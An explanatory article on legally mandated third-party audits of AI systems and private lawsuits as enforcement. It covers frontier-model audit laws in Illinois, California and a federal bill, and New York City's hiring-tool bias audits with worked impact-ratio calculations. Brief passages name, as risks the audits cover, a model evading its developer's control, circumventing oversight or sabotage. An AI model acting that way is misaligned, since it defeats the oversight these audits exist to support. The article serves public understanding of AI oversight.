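# Mandatory third-party audits of AI systems and private lawsuits as enforcement

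## What a compulsory audit is, and who can enforce it

A third-party audit of an AI system is a check by an outside body, against stated criteria, that ends in a signed report others can rely on. Some companies buy such audits voluntarily. Legislators in a few places now require them, and some statutes and bills also let an injured person sue a company that breaks its duties. Audits and lawsuits both address the problem that the company that builds or runs an AI system knows far more about it than anyone outside. A legal duty therefore achieves little unless an outsider can detect a breach and has the power to act on it.

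Much of this law is very new. On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a law requiring independent audits of the companies that develop the most powerful models. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first such state mandate. In September California enacted two laws on who may act as an AI auditor. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would extend annual audits to the whole country, according to PolicyRisk's summary.

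Advocates often compare AI audits to financial audits. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* likens AI auditors to the accounting firms that vouch for large companies' books, and that a single fraud can ruin, as Enron's ruined Arthur Andersen. In both cases, an outside firm signs a statement that strangers rely on. The comparison is weaker for what the auditor checks, because accountants have detailed rules about what a correct set of accounts looks like. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington non-profit, says it is still notoriously hard to build AI tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure.

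### The audit and its neighbours

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, observes that people often use "audit", "evaluation", "impact assessment" and "assurance" interchangeably, and so expect different things from the same exercise. Her example is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to make it misbehave. Looking for unforeseen harms requires many kinds of people who are free to choose their own methods, while checking a particular safeguard requires specialists and a fixed protocol. A law that required "red-teaming" without specifying its purpose could result in either kind of test.

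The *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Edward Markey, covers algorithms that affect jobs, credit, housing and similar matters. Under the bill, a developer first reviews its own system to judge whether it could plausibly harm anyone. If it finds no plausible harm, it files that finding with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, and need not hire an auditor. A developer whose internal review misses a plausible harm can therefore avoid an outside audit.

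In a customer's review, the buyer checks the supplier. Under the same bill, a developer can satisfy its customers by letting them (or an auditor they pick) assess it, or by hiring an independent auditor itself and giving the report to any customer who asks. Such a review mainly protects the customer. Whether it also protects people affected by the customer's decisions depends on what the customer chooses to examine.

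A model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. An auditor may rely on model evaluations without running any. METR, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, run such tests for dangerous capabilities. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separates generating facts from analysing evidence. A capability test generates a fact, while METR was analysing evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models and asked whether the material supported the conclusion. Shlegeris suspects that the two jobs need different skills and sees no obvious reason for one organisation to do both.

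An impact assessment examines how a system affects people once it is in use. Under the Senate bill, an employer that uses a hiring algorithm would check every year whether the algorithm had caused harm, and would have to bring in an independent auditor if it found any. The term does not specify who does the work, so an impact assessment can be an internal review, an audit, or one followed by the other.

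A certification is a public statement that a product, or a company's way of working, meets a standard. Under the EU's AI Act, a notified body (an organisation that a member state has approved for the purpose) issues a certificate when a system passes its conformity assessment, the pre-sale check that it meets the legal requirements. An audit report, by contrast, can list many failures and still be a good audit. The Senate bill would require companies to publish a notice that the audit "does not guarantee that this algorithm is safe".

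An audit is also not a licence. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, makes this point about a federal draft of June 2026, which relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release.

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what a law or its own published plan requires, while an adequacy assessment checks whether the company's safety measures are good enough. A company that follows a weak plan can pass the compliance audit and still fail the adequacy assessment.

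Audits also differ in independence. Bogen grades assessments by who controls the choice of systems, the questions and the publication of findings. The scale runs from a company examining itself to outsiders who choose what to examine and how to describe it. Most compulsory audits fall somewhere between, because the auditor has no stake in the result, but a statute sets the scope and the audited company often pays the fee.

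### The parties, and what passes between them

The developer builds the system, and the deployer uses it on people or for business. One company can be both. The auditor examines the developer or the deployer. A regulator, or a state's attorney general (its chief legal officer), can demand documents and seek penalties. The person affected by the system, such as a job applicant, usually has no contract with the developer and has never heard of the auditor.

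Another body may decide who counts as an auditor, as the Government Operations Agency does in California. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are outside assessors with proven expertise in the risks of AI systems. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them, for instance over conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the companion law, which creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a covered audit, roughly one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

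The company pays the auditor and gives it access. Under the Senate bill, AB 1405 and the Illinois act, the auditor delivers its report to the company, which passes it on where the law requires wider circulation. The Senate bill gives a company 30 days to send the full evaluation to the FTC and post a summary on its website, and the company may remove trade secrets from the summary. The applicant gets the public summary and a notice of at most 500 words, and can complain to the company or the regulator or, where the law allows it, sue.

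### Two companies to keep in mind

The first example is a vendor that sells CV-screening software to 200 employers. An applicant uploads a CV, the software scores it, and the employer interviews the applicants with the highest scores. The vendor is the developer and each employer is a deployer.

An auditor of the vendor, working to the list in the U.S. Senate bill, would examine:

- which inputs the software uses and what it produces from them;
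- where the training data came from, and whether it represents the groups of people who will apply;
- how the vendor tested the software across those groups, and whether the tests resembled real hiring;
- whether some other method would do less harm.

The audit mainly compares a tool's results between groups such as sexes or races. An audit that makes only this comparison is a bias audit, which New York City already requires of employers that use such tools.

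The employers have duties too, because the same software can behave differently at a hospital and at a warehouse, where the applicants, jobs and cut-off scores differ. The bill has each deployer judge whether harm is plausible in its own setting and hire an auditor if it is. For this one product, that could mean 201 evaluations before deployment, one for the vendor and one for each employer, and up to 200 impact assessments every year afterwards. Each employer whose auditor completed an assessment would send the vendor a summary, and the vendor would have to compare the software's performance in the field with its performance in testing. The vendor can spot a pattern across all the employers' applicants, whereas each employer sees only its own.

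The other company is a frontier developer with several models on the market. The state laws discussed here define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The harms feared from such models are much larger. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model, for example, gives expert help with a biological weapon or evades its developer's control. There may have been no such incidents, so an auditor cannot compare their rates between groups, as with rejected CVs.

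So the auditor looks mainly at the company. The central document is the frontier AI framework, the developer's published plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the company applied the danger thresholds it had announced, put the promised safeguards in place before release, and secured the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. The auditor also checks which senior person has the authority to see that staff follow the plan. A developer with several models still has one framework and one annual audit, but the auditor would have to check each new release against the framework. Unlike the CV audit, which covers a product and its use, the frontier audit covers an organisation, and a good result is rather weak evidence of how any single model will behave.

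### Three routes to a court or a penalty

Suppose the audit never took place, or it took place and the company ignored it. Who can do anything about that?

Public enforcement means that a regulator or attorney general investigates, issues orders or seeks penalties. Under the Illinois act, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The money goes into a state fund. People harmed by a violation receive none of it and cannot compel the attorney general to bring a case.

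A private right of action is a clause in a statute that lets a private person sue over a breach of that statute. The Senate bill contains a strong one. An individual or a class could sue, and a court could award three times their losses or $15,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. The $15,000 is an example of statutory damages, which the law fixes in advance so that claimants don't have to prove the amount of their loss. A rejected applicant can seldom show what a missed interview was worth, but 1,000 applicants with one violation each could claim $15 million. The bill would also void clauses that send such disputes to private arbitration. Claimants would first have to notify the FTC and their state attorney general, who would have 60 days to say whether they will join the case.

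The claimant must prove a breach of the statute, and because the statute requires commissioning an audit, failing to do so could itself be the breach. In federal court, the claimant would also need standing, which requires a concrete injury, and an applicant who got the job would struggle to show one.

Ordinary liability claims don't need an AI statute. Under tort law, a person can sue a company for negligence if its lack of reasonable care caused an injury. Product liability law covers injuries from defective products, though whether software counts as a product is disputed. Discrimination law applies most directly to the CV-screening case. Many discrimination claims also rest on a private right of action, but it comes from an older, more general statute, and the claims depend on unequal treatment or results. Whether anyone carried out an audit is at most evidence.

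These claims are hard to win when they concern an algorithm. A disparate impact claim challenges a practice that looks neutral but harms a protected group more than others. According to the ACLU of Oregon, a civil liberties group, the claimant needs statistics showing the disproportionate harm and a less discriminatory practice that would have served the same purpose. The vendor and the employers hold those statistics, while the applicant has only a rejection email. AI companies sometimes refuse to disclose their algorithms, calling them trade secrets. Some civil rights laws don't allow individuals to bring disparate impact claims at all.

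A statute can bar private lawsuits over violations of its own requirements while leaving other lawsuits available. The Illinois act creates no private right of action, but it does not limit rights or remedies under existing law. Someone injured by a frontier model in Illinois could not sue the developer for skipping its audit, but could still sue for negligence over the injury itself.

### Two separate choices

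Legislators can require audits, allow private lawsuits, do both, or do neither. People debating AI bills often discuss the two together, as if strict laws had both and lenient laws had neither.

| | Private people can sue under the statute | Public bodies alone enforce the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit required | Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (a bill) | Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
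| No outside audit required | Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |

Combining mandatory audits with private lawsuits is the least tested approach. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the Senate bill as introduced in August 2026, eight months after Markey filed it. The Illinois act, which has been enacted, pairs audits with public enforcement alone. A 2025 draft of California's AB 1018 took a similar approach to hiring. According to LegiPlex's summary, it paired outside audits of automated decision systems with civil actions by the attorney general and other public bodies.

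Illinois's older biometric privacy statute, from 2008, relies on private lawsuits and requires no outside audits. It lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent. For frontier models, Illinois legislators made the opposite choice, relying on auditors and the attorney general.

For its main duties, California's frontier law neither requires third-party audits nor allows private lawsuits. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and only the attorney general can seek civil penalties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three state frontier laws, finds no independent audit requirement in California or New York.

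California's two auditor laws of September 2026 did not change that. SB 813 regulates the people who offer audits, and it expressly does not require anyone to undergo one as a condition of developing or using an AI system. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) nonetheless refers to the state's "new audit requirements". A company might still want an audit for its defence, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

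## Audits of frontier developers: checking compliance and judging adequacy

Suppose the frontier developer from the first section has a weak frontier AI framework. The framework promises extra safeguards only once a model can design a new pathogen without human help. Before each release, two employees ask the model twenty biology questions and send the answers to a vice-president, who signs a form. The company does all of this on schedule for every model.

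Suppose a company's safety plan requires employees to give a model a twenty-question test, confirm that it scores below a threshold, and file a form. If they did all this, an auditor checking compliance would find nothing wrong. But the model might still be able to coach a biology graduate through making a known pathogen, a danger that the plan ignores and the test would probably miss. Someone assessing adequacy would start with that gap and fail the company.

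Now suppose a rival has a far better plan, under which outside specialists test every model monthly, but the tests weren't done in two months of the year. A compliance auditor would report a deviation at the rival and none at the first company, although the first company is more dangerous. If regulators penalise only broken promises, companies also have a reason to make fewer and vaguer ones.

Compliance audits are hard to separate from adequacy assessments when a company's promises are vague. Suppose a company promises in its plan to apply safeguards "sufficient to keep risk low". A compliance auditor could accept the company's word that its safeguards were sufficient, but the audit would then be nearly worthless. Otherwise the auditor has to judge independently whether they were sufficient, which is an adequacy assessment.

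There is still a reasonable case for auditing only compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's frontier law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while delay leaves society exposed. California's law lets the companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims. Even if nobody yet knows what a good plan contains, an auditor can confirm that a company does what it published. Outsiders can then read the plan and see that the pathogen threshold is too high. Whether the company raises its standards after that depends on how much its customers, critics and legislators care.

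### The Illinois audit, step by step

The act passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires a compliance audit, in which the auditor checks whether the developer complied with Section 10 of the act and need not test any model. Some descriptions suggest that the models themselves are audited. For example, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls the act the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models.

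The duty falls on "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained or started to train a frontier model and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any business counts, so a small AI laboratory owned by a large retailer would qualify. A start-up with $400 million in sales would fall below the threshold even if it had raised billions from investors.

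Audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The Illinois duty to publish and follow a framework also starts on 1 January 2028. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the public may not see the first report until late 2028 or even 2029.

**What the auditor checks.** Section 10 contains more than the duty to follow a framework. A large developer must also:

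- review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days;
- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, including summaries of its risk assessments;
- send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally;
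- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

The audit does not cover the duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections of the act. The auditor would look at incident response only as a topic in the company's plan.

The framework has to cover ten topics, among them danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. For each topic, it must describe how the company "approaches" the matter, but the act sets no minimum standard. One topic is the use of third parties to assess whether safeguards work. On a literal reading, a company could cover it by explaining that it rarely uses them. The weak plan about pathogens would also pass if it included something on all ten topics. A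 company could lower its standards during the year, publish the new version with a justification, and then follow that version. The auditor would check that the justification exists but would have no duty to assess its quality.

The ban on misleading statements is the one provision that may require the Illinois auditor to judge adequacy. If the company announces that its safeguards have made biological misuse practically impossible, the auditor cannot tell whether the statement complies with Section 10 without asking whether the safeguards work. The act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a cautious auditor could probably avoid giving a firm answer.

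The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. It may also impose security rules that restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor to keep or remove documents, and confine the review to the company's premises. The clause does not mention interviews with staff or direct use of the models. An auditor could argue that "materials" covers whatever the audit requires, but an uncooperative company would have some basis for refusing. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and no financial interest in the company.

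The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied" with Section 10, a phrase the act does not define. For any material deviation, the report must describe what happened, explain why, and recommend improvements to the company's processes for ensuring compliance, so the auditor has no duty to propose a better plan. The report must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real power to implement it.

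The remaining contents help readers judge the audit itself. They include the names of the people who worked on it, any conflicts of interest, the methods used and the kind of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report.

The auditor delivers the report to the company. Within 30 days, the company must post a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company chooses what to redact. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

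The attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties, therefore receives the redacted version. Officials can request access to the report, but the act also allows redactions when they do. The act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to have some. But it does not require the company to provide them, so the attorney general would presumably have to use general investigative powers to obtain an unredacted copy.

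A bill in the New York State Senate would introduce similar audits in the state. A verifier unaffiliated with the developer would check whether the developer complies with its own framework.

### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would require checks of both compliance and adequacy, depending on the developer's size. Its thresholds count spending as well as revenue.

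| Category | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: large frontier developer | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year | No threshold | Annual compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act: large frontier developer | Over $50 million in the past 36 months | At least $1 billion in the past 36 months | Annual compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act: very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in the past 36 months | At least $10 billion in the past 36 months | Annual compliance audit and continuing adequacy assessment |

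A start-up that had earned $60 million and spent $2 billion over three years would need a compliance audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois. Under the federal bill, a developer must exceed both figures in its row. This requirement matters more at the highest thresholds, where a laboratory that had spent $30 billion and earned $4 billion would not need an adequacy assessment, however capable its models were. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

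The federal compliance audit provision copies much of the Illinois clause, including the contents of the report and the 30-day deadline for publication. Its scope is narrower, because the auditor checks only whether the developer complied with its framework, not whether its other statements are true. The auditor has wider access, which expressly includes personnel and systems. A developer that redacts a published document must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

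The bill would also require the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. Every large developer's framework must conform to them, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors. A good rule on biological thresholds could make the weak plan unlawful. The compliance auditor might still not report the problem, since the auditor compares the company's conduct with its plan. Comparing the plan with the federal minimum appears to be the Under Secretary's job.

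Above the second threshold, a developer must hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. This duty would begin a year after the first IVO with capacity for the work gets its licence. The IVO assesses whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, for models used internally as well as those released. It can see unredacted records and question staff. Any security restrictions must be "narrowly tailored", and the IVO must describe in its report any material limit on what it could see.

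Say that the company with the weak pathogen threshold has grown into this tier, and its IVO concludes that the threshold is too high. The procedure would then run as follows:

1. The IVO sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary simultaneously. The report identifies the weakness and recommends a correction.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do.
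3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the first report, the company sends the Under Secretary a response that includes the IVO's opinion. By the same deadline, it publishes a summary of the assessment and a redacted copy.

The Under Secretary must review a redaction if the Under Secretary, the U.S. attorney general or a participating state attorney general considers it too broad. The company does not have to publish the IVO's opinion on the correction, so the public could learn that the IVO had found a serious weakness without learning whether the IVO considered the correction adequate.

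The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least once every six months. If it discovers that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for example because a model has shown an unexpected ability, it must send a supplementary report within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time. If the IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model.

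Short of such an emergency, the company has more freedom than this timetable suggests. The bill penalises a very large developer that fails to hire an IVO, denies it access, ignores its report or misrepresents the response, but no clause in the section on IVOs plainly requires the company to make a recommended correction. The Under Secretary's regulations are to cover when corrective action becomes mandatory, so how much an adequacy finding binds the company would depend heavily on rules that nobody has written yet.

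### What counts as acceptable

The IVO needs a standard for "adequate". The U.S. House of Representatives text defines one, which it calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards meet this standard if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

The most natural reading is a comparison of expected values. Write B for the expected benefits of the model. For each possible catastrophe, take its probability with the safeguards in place, p, and multiply it by the harm it would do, H. The safeguards are acceptable if

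B > p₁H₁ + p₂H₂ + …

An example with invented figures shows how hard an IVO's judgment would be. Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $50 billion, and the only possible catastrophe is a pandemic that would do $5 trillion of harm. The model passes if the probability of the pandemic is below 1% and fails if it is above that. The IVO would have to tell a probability of 0.5% from one of 2% for an event that has never happened, and competent experts could easily disagree by that factor of four.

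The benefits are uncertain too. A specialist in biological weapons has no special skill in predicting a model's economic effects, and the obvious source for a forecast is the developer, which has an incentive to overstate the benefits. The definition does not say whose benefits count or over what period. Profits for shareholders and cheaper software for customers might count as benefits alongside new medicines, while the deaths weighed against them could fall on people who never used the model. The bill also doesn't say how to value a life, which is necessary to weigh these benefits against the deaths.

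The definition also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. If the benefits doubled to $100 billion, the same calculation would permit a pandemic risk of up to 2%. The definition doesn't distinguish between a model that cures diseases, for which that risk might be acceptable, and one that merely sells well, for which it is harder to defend.

The comparison also uses totals. Suppose the probability of the pandemic is 0.8%, so the expected harm is $40 billion and the model passes. An extra safeguard costing $100 million would halve the probability and remove $20 billion of expected harm, so a sensible regulator would want the company to buy it. Under a literal reading of the definition, however, the existing safeguards are already acceptable and the IVO has no deficiency to report.

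A fixed ceiling on the probability of catastrophe would remove the need to weigh benefits, but the probability would be just as hard to estimate. The ceiling could also block a model that would save many more lives than it put at risk, which is presumably why the drafters wanted to compare risks with benefits.

In practice, an IVO would probably choose things it can check, such as how often testers defeat a safeguard or how well the company protects its model weights, and treat good results as a sign that the risk is acceptable, instead of doing this sum. To get a licence, each applicant must submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary must then find that every element is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation in the models the applicant assesses. Much of the decision about acceptable risk would therefore happen at licensing, where panels of experts on particular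 dangers may advise.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers this flexibility a strength of the bill. He argues that a federal framework has to adapt as capabilities and best practices change, and that licensing assessors makes this easier than writing detailed technical standards into the statute. But the flexibility also means that two IVOs with different approved methods could reach different verdicts on the same company.

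The licensing rules also affect how strict an IVO is likely to be. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer failed to act. IVOs therefore have a reason to report every doubt. This is better than silence, but a long list of recommendations may make the important ones hard to find.

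### California's rules for assessors

California's two auditor laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, leave frontier developers free to go without an audit.

SB 813 uses the federal bill's term, "independent verification organisation" (IVO), for a body with a different role. The largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed IVO, whereas hiring one designated by California would be optional. California's designation criteria are due the day Illinois audits start, so developers choosing their first Illinois auditor may not have a Californian list to consult.

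AB 1405, which creates the public registry of auditors, is closer to the compliance model because it covers audits of a company's controls for obeying state law.

Voluntary assessment is likely to attract the companies that need it least. A developer with careful safeguards can benefit from an outside opinion, whereas the developer with the weak pathogen threshold would be paying for an unfavorable report. Large customers or insurers could change this by requiring an assessment, and companies may also want the report as evidence in case someone sues them. Until one of those pressures becomes strong, California's laws will mostly improve the quality of audits that better-run companies were already inclined to buy. Ziosi concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment.

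### Where the federal bill stands, and who supports it

The FRONTIER Act is not law. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, and the record showed no further action by early September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

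The text passed by the Illinois General Assembly lets the state's emergency management agency designate a federal law as a substitute for the Illinois act. Developers that comply with that federal law then count as complying with the state act. One condition is that the federal law requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. The FRONTIER Act would instead displace state rules on frontier audits altogether.

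OpenAI has gradually moved towards supporting compulsory audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company endorsed the framework shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires an audit. On 15 September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had expressed support at a meeting with lawmakers for the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, though it endorsed only parts of the bill.

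Anthropic endorsed California's frontier law in September 2025, shortly before the legislature passed it. The law requires no outside audit, so the endorsement gives little indication of which kind of audit, if any, the company would accept as a legal duty.

Civil society groups have disagreed mainly over what the states would lose in exchange for federal audits. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June 2026 discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed. According to Capitol Releases, the draft's sponsors then spent seven weeks taking comments, narrowed the limits on state law and sharpened the auditing provisions, and Public Knowledge endorsed the result. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, made a similar shift. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Purser called the new version the strongest AI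 safety proposal to date, while asking for further improvements.

Fathom, a non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, has the clearest stake in adequacy assessment, because an audit limited to compliance would leave out the IVO's main task of judging whether the plan is good enough. Fathom welcomed the bill as the first federal blueprint for independent verification and offered to help refine it. OpenAI, by contrast, says it wants a uniform national standard, which a compliance audit alone could provide.

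## Audits of hiring tools and other high-risk systems

Unlike the catastrophes feared from frontier models, hiring software's decisions number in the thousands each year, and an auditor can count them. If the software rejects women far more often than men, the auditor can see the difference in the records, even though no rejected applicant could tell from her own case. New York City's mandatory audit is based on these counts. The European Union requires a much broader examination of hiring software but lets the company that makes the software conduct it.

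### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for a job in the city unless an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year. The law covers screening at any stage of hiring or promotion, but only for people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion. It does not cover software that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply.

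The tool must use machine learning or a similar statistical technique to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking. The output must also carry enough weight in the decision. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), it does if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

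Two customers of the CV-screening vendor could therefore face different requirements. A customer that interviews the 40 applicants with the highest scores needs an audit, but one that shows the same scores to a recruiter, who must give them no more weight than a written test, does not. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit and does not file that decision with anyone.

The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for a tool's bias audit, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide to common questions. A vendor may still commission an audit of its own product, and several employers may share it, but an employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own data. The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool, and must not be employed by the vendor or the employer or have a financial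 stake in either. The city keeps no list of approved auditors.

The central calculation is a division. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward, and the impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the software selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the selection rates are 30% and 50%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median score of all applicants.

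The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined. The combined categories can show a much larger gap than sex alone. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and women have a ratio of 0.82. But only 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, so Asian women have a ratio of 0.33.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. But an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.6 can publish the figure and keep using the tool without violating the city's audit law. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the employer may be violating those.

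The employer must post a summary of the audit in the careers section of its website. The summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the number of people whose sex or race the auditor did not know, and the rates and ratios. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least 10 business days in advance, that it will use a tool and what the tool will assess. It doesn't have to offer them another way to apply.

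### What the ratio catches and what it misses

A number is easier to check than an opinion that safeguards are "adequate", because two auditors with the same records should get the same ratio, and an outsider with the counts can repeat the calculation. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to automate the required tests.

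Because audits report the same figures, researchers can also compare employers. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116. In 53%, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. Outsiders would have had little chance of learning this without compulsory publication.

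Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54% of the same audits. This is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires, so some auditors had evidently chosen a different comparison group.

A more serious problem is that the median may have nothing to do with who gets an interview. If the vendor's software scores 100 women and 100 men, and 48 women and 52 men score above the median, the published ratio is a reassuring 0.92. But an employer that interviews only the top 20 might see 5 women and 15 men, a ratio of 0.33 that the required scoring calculation would not reveal.

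Audits that pool data from several employers can also hide bias. Suppose a hospital selects 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, while a warehouse using the same software selects 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men. At each employer, the selection rate for the less favoured sex is 0.67 times the rate for the other. Their combined records show 100 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men selected, a ratio of 1. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in the published audits came from the employer that had posted the report.

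Then there are the applicants who don't state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, some of this information was missing, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. The city forbids auditors to fill the gap by guessing, for example with software that infers race. To see how much the gap could matter, the researchers calculated limits on each group's selection rate. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants are unknown, then

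s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

The limits come from counting all the unknown applicants as members of the group, and supposing that the tool rejected them all for the lower limit or selected them all for the upper. For example, if a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and there are another 50 applicants of unknown sex, the reported ratio for women is 0.8. With the men's rate held at 50%, the women's ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

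On this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is close to a worst case because, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge, the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Even so, many audits' favorable results depend on which applicants didn't report their demographic information.

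Small groups also cause difficulty because one decision can change their ratio substantially. In the city's example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids giving one decision too much weight, but it can leave the smallest minorities without a ratio.

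An employer without enough records may use test data, and the city has set no requirements for that data. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of audit reports. Some audits used a random-number function to generate applicants' scores, so the results did not measure anything about the tool.

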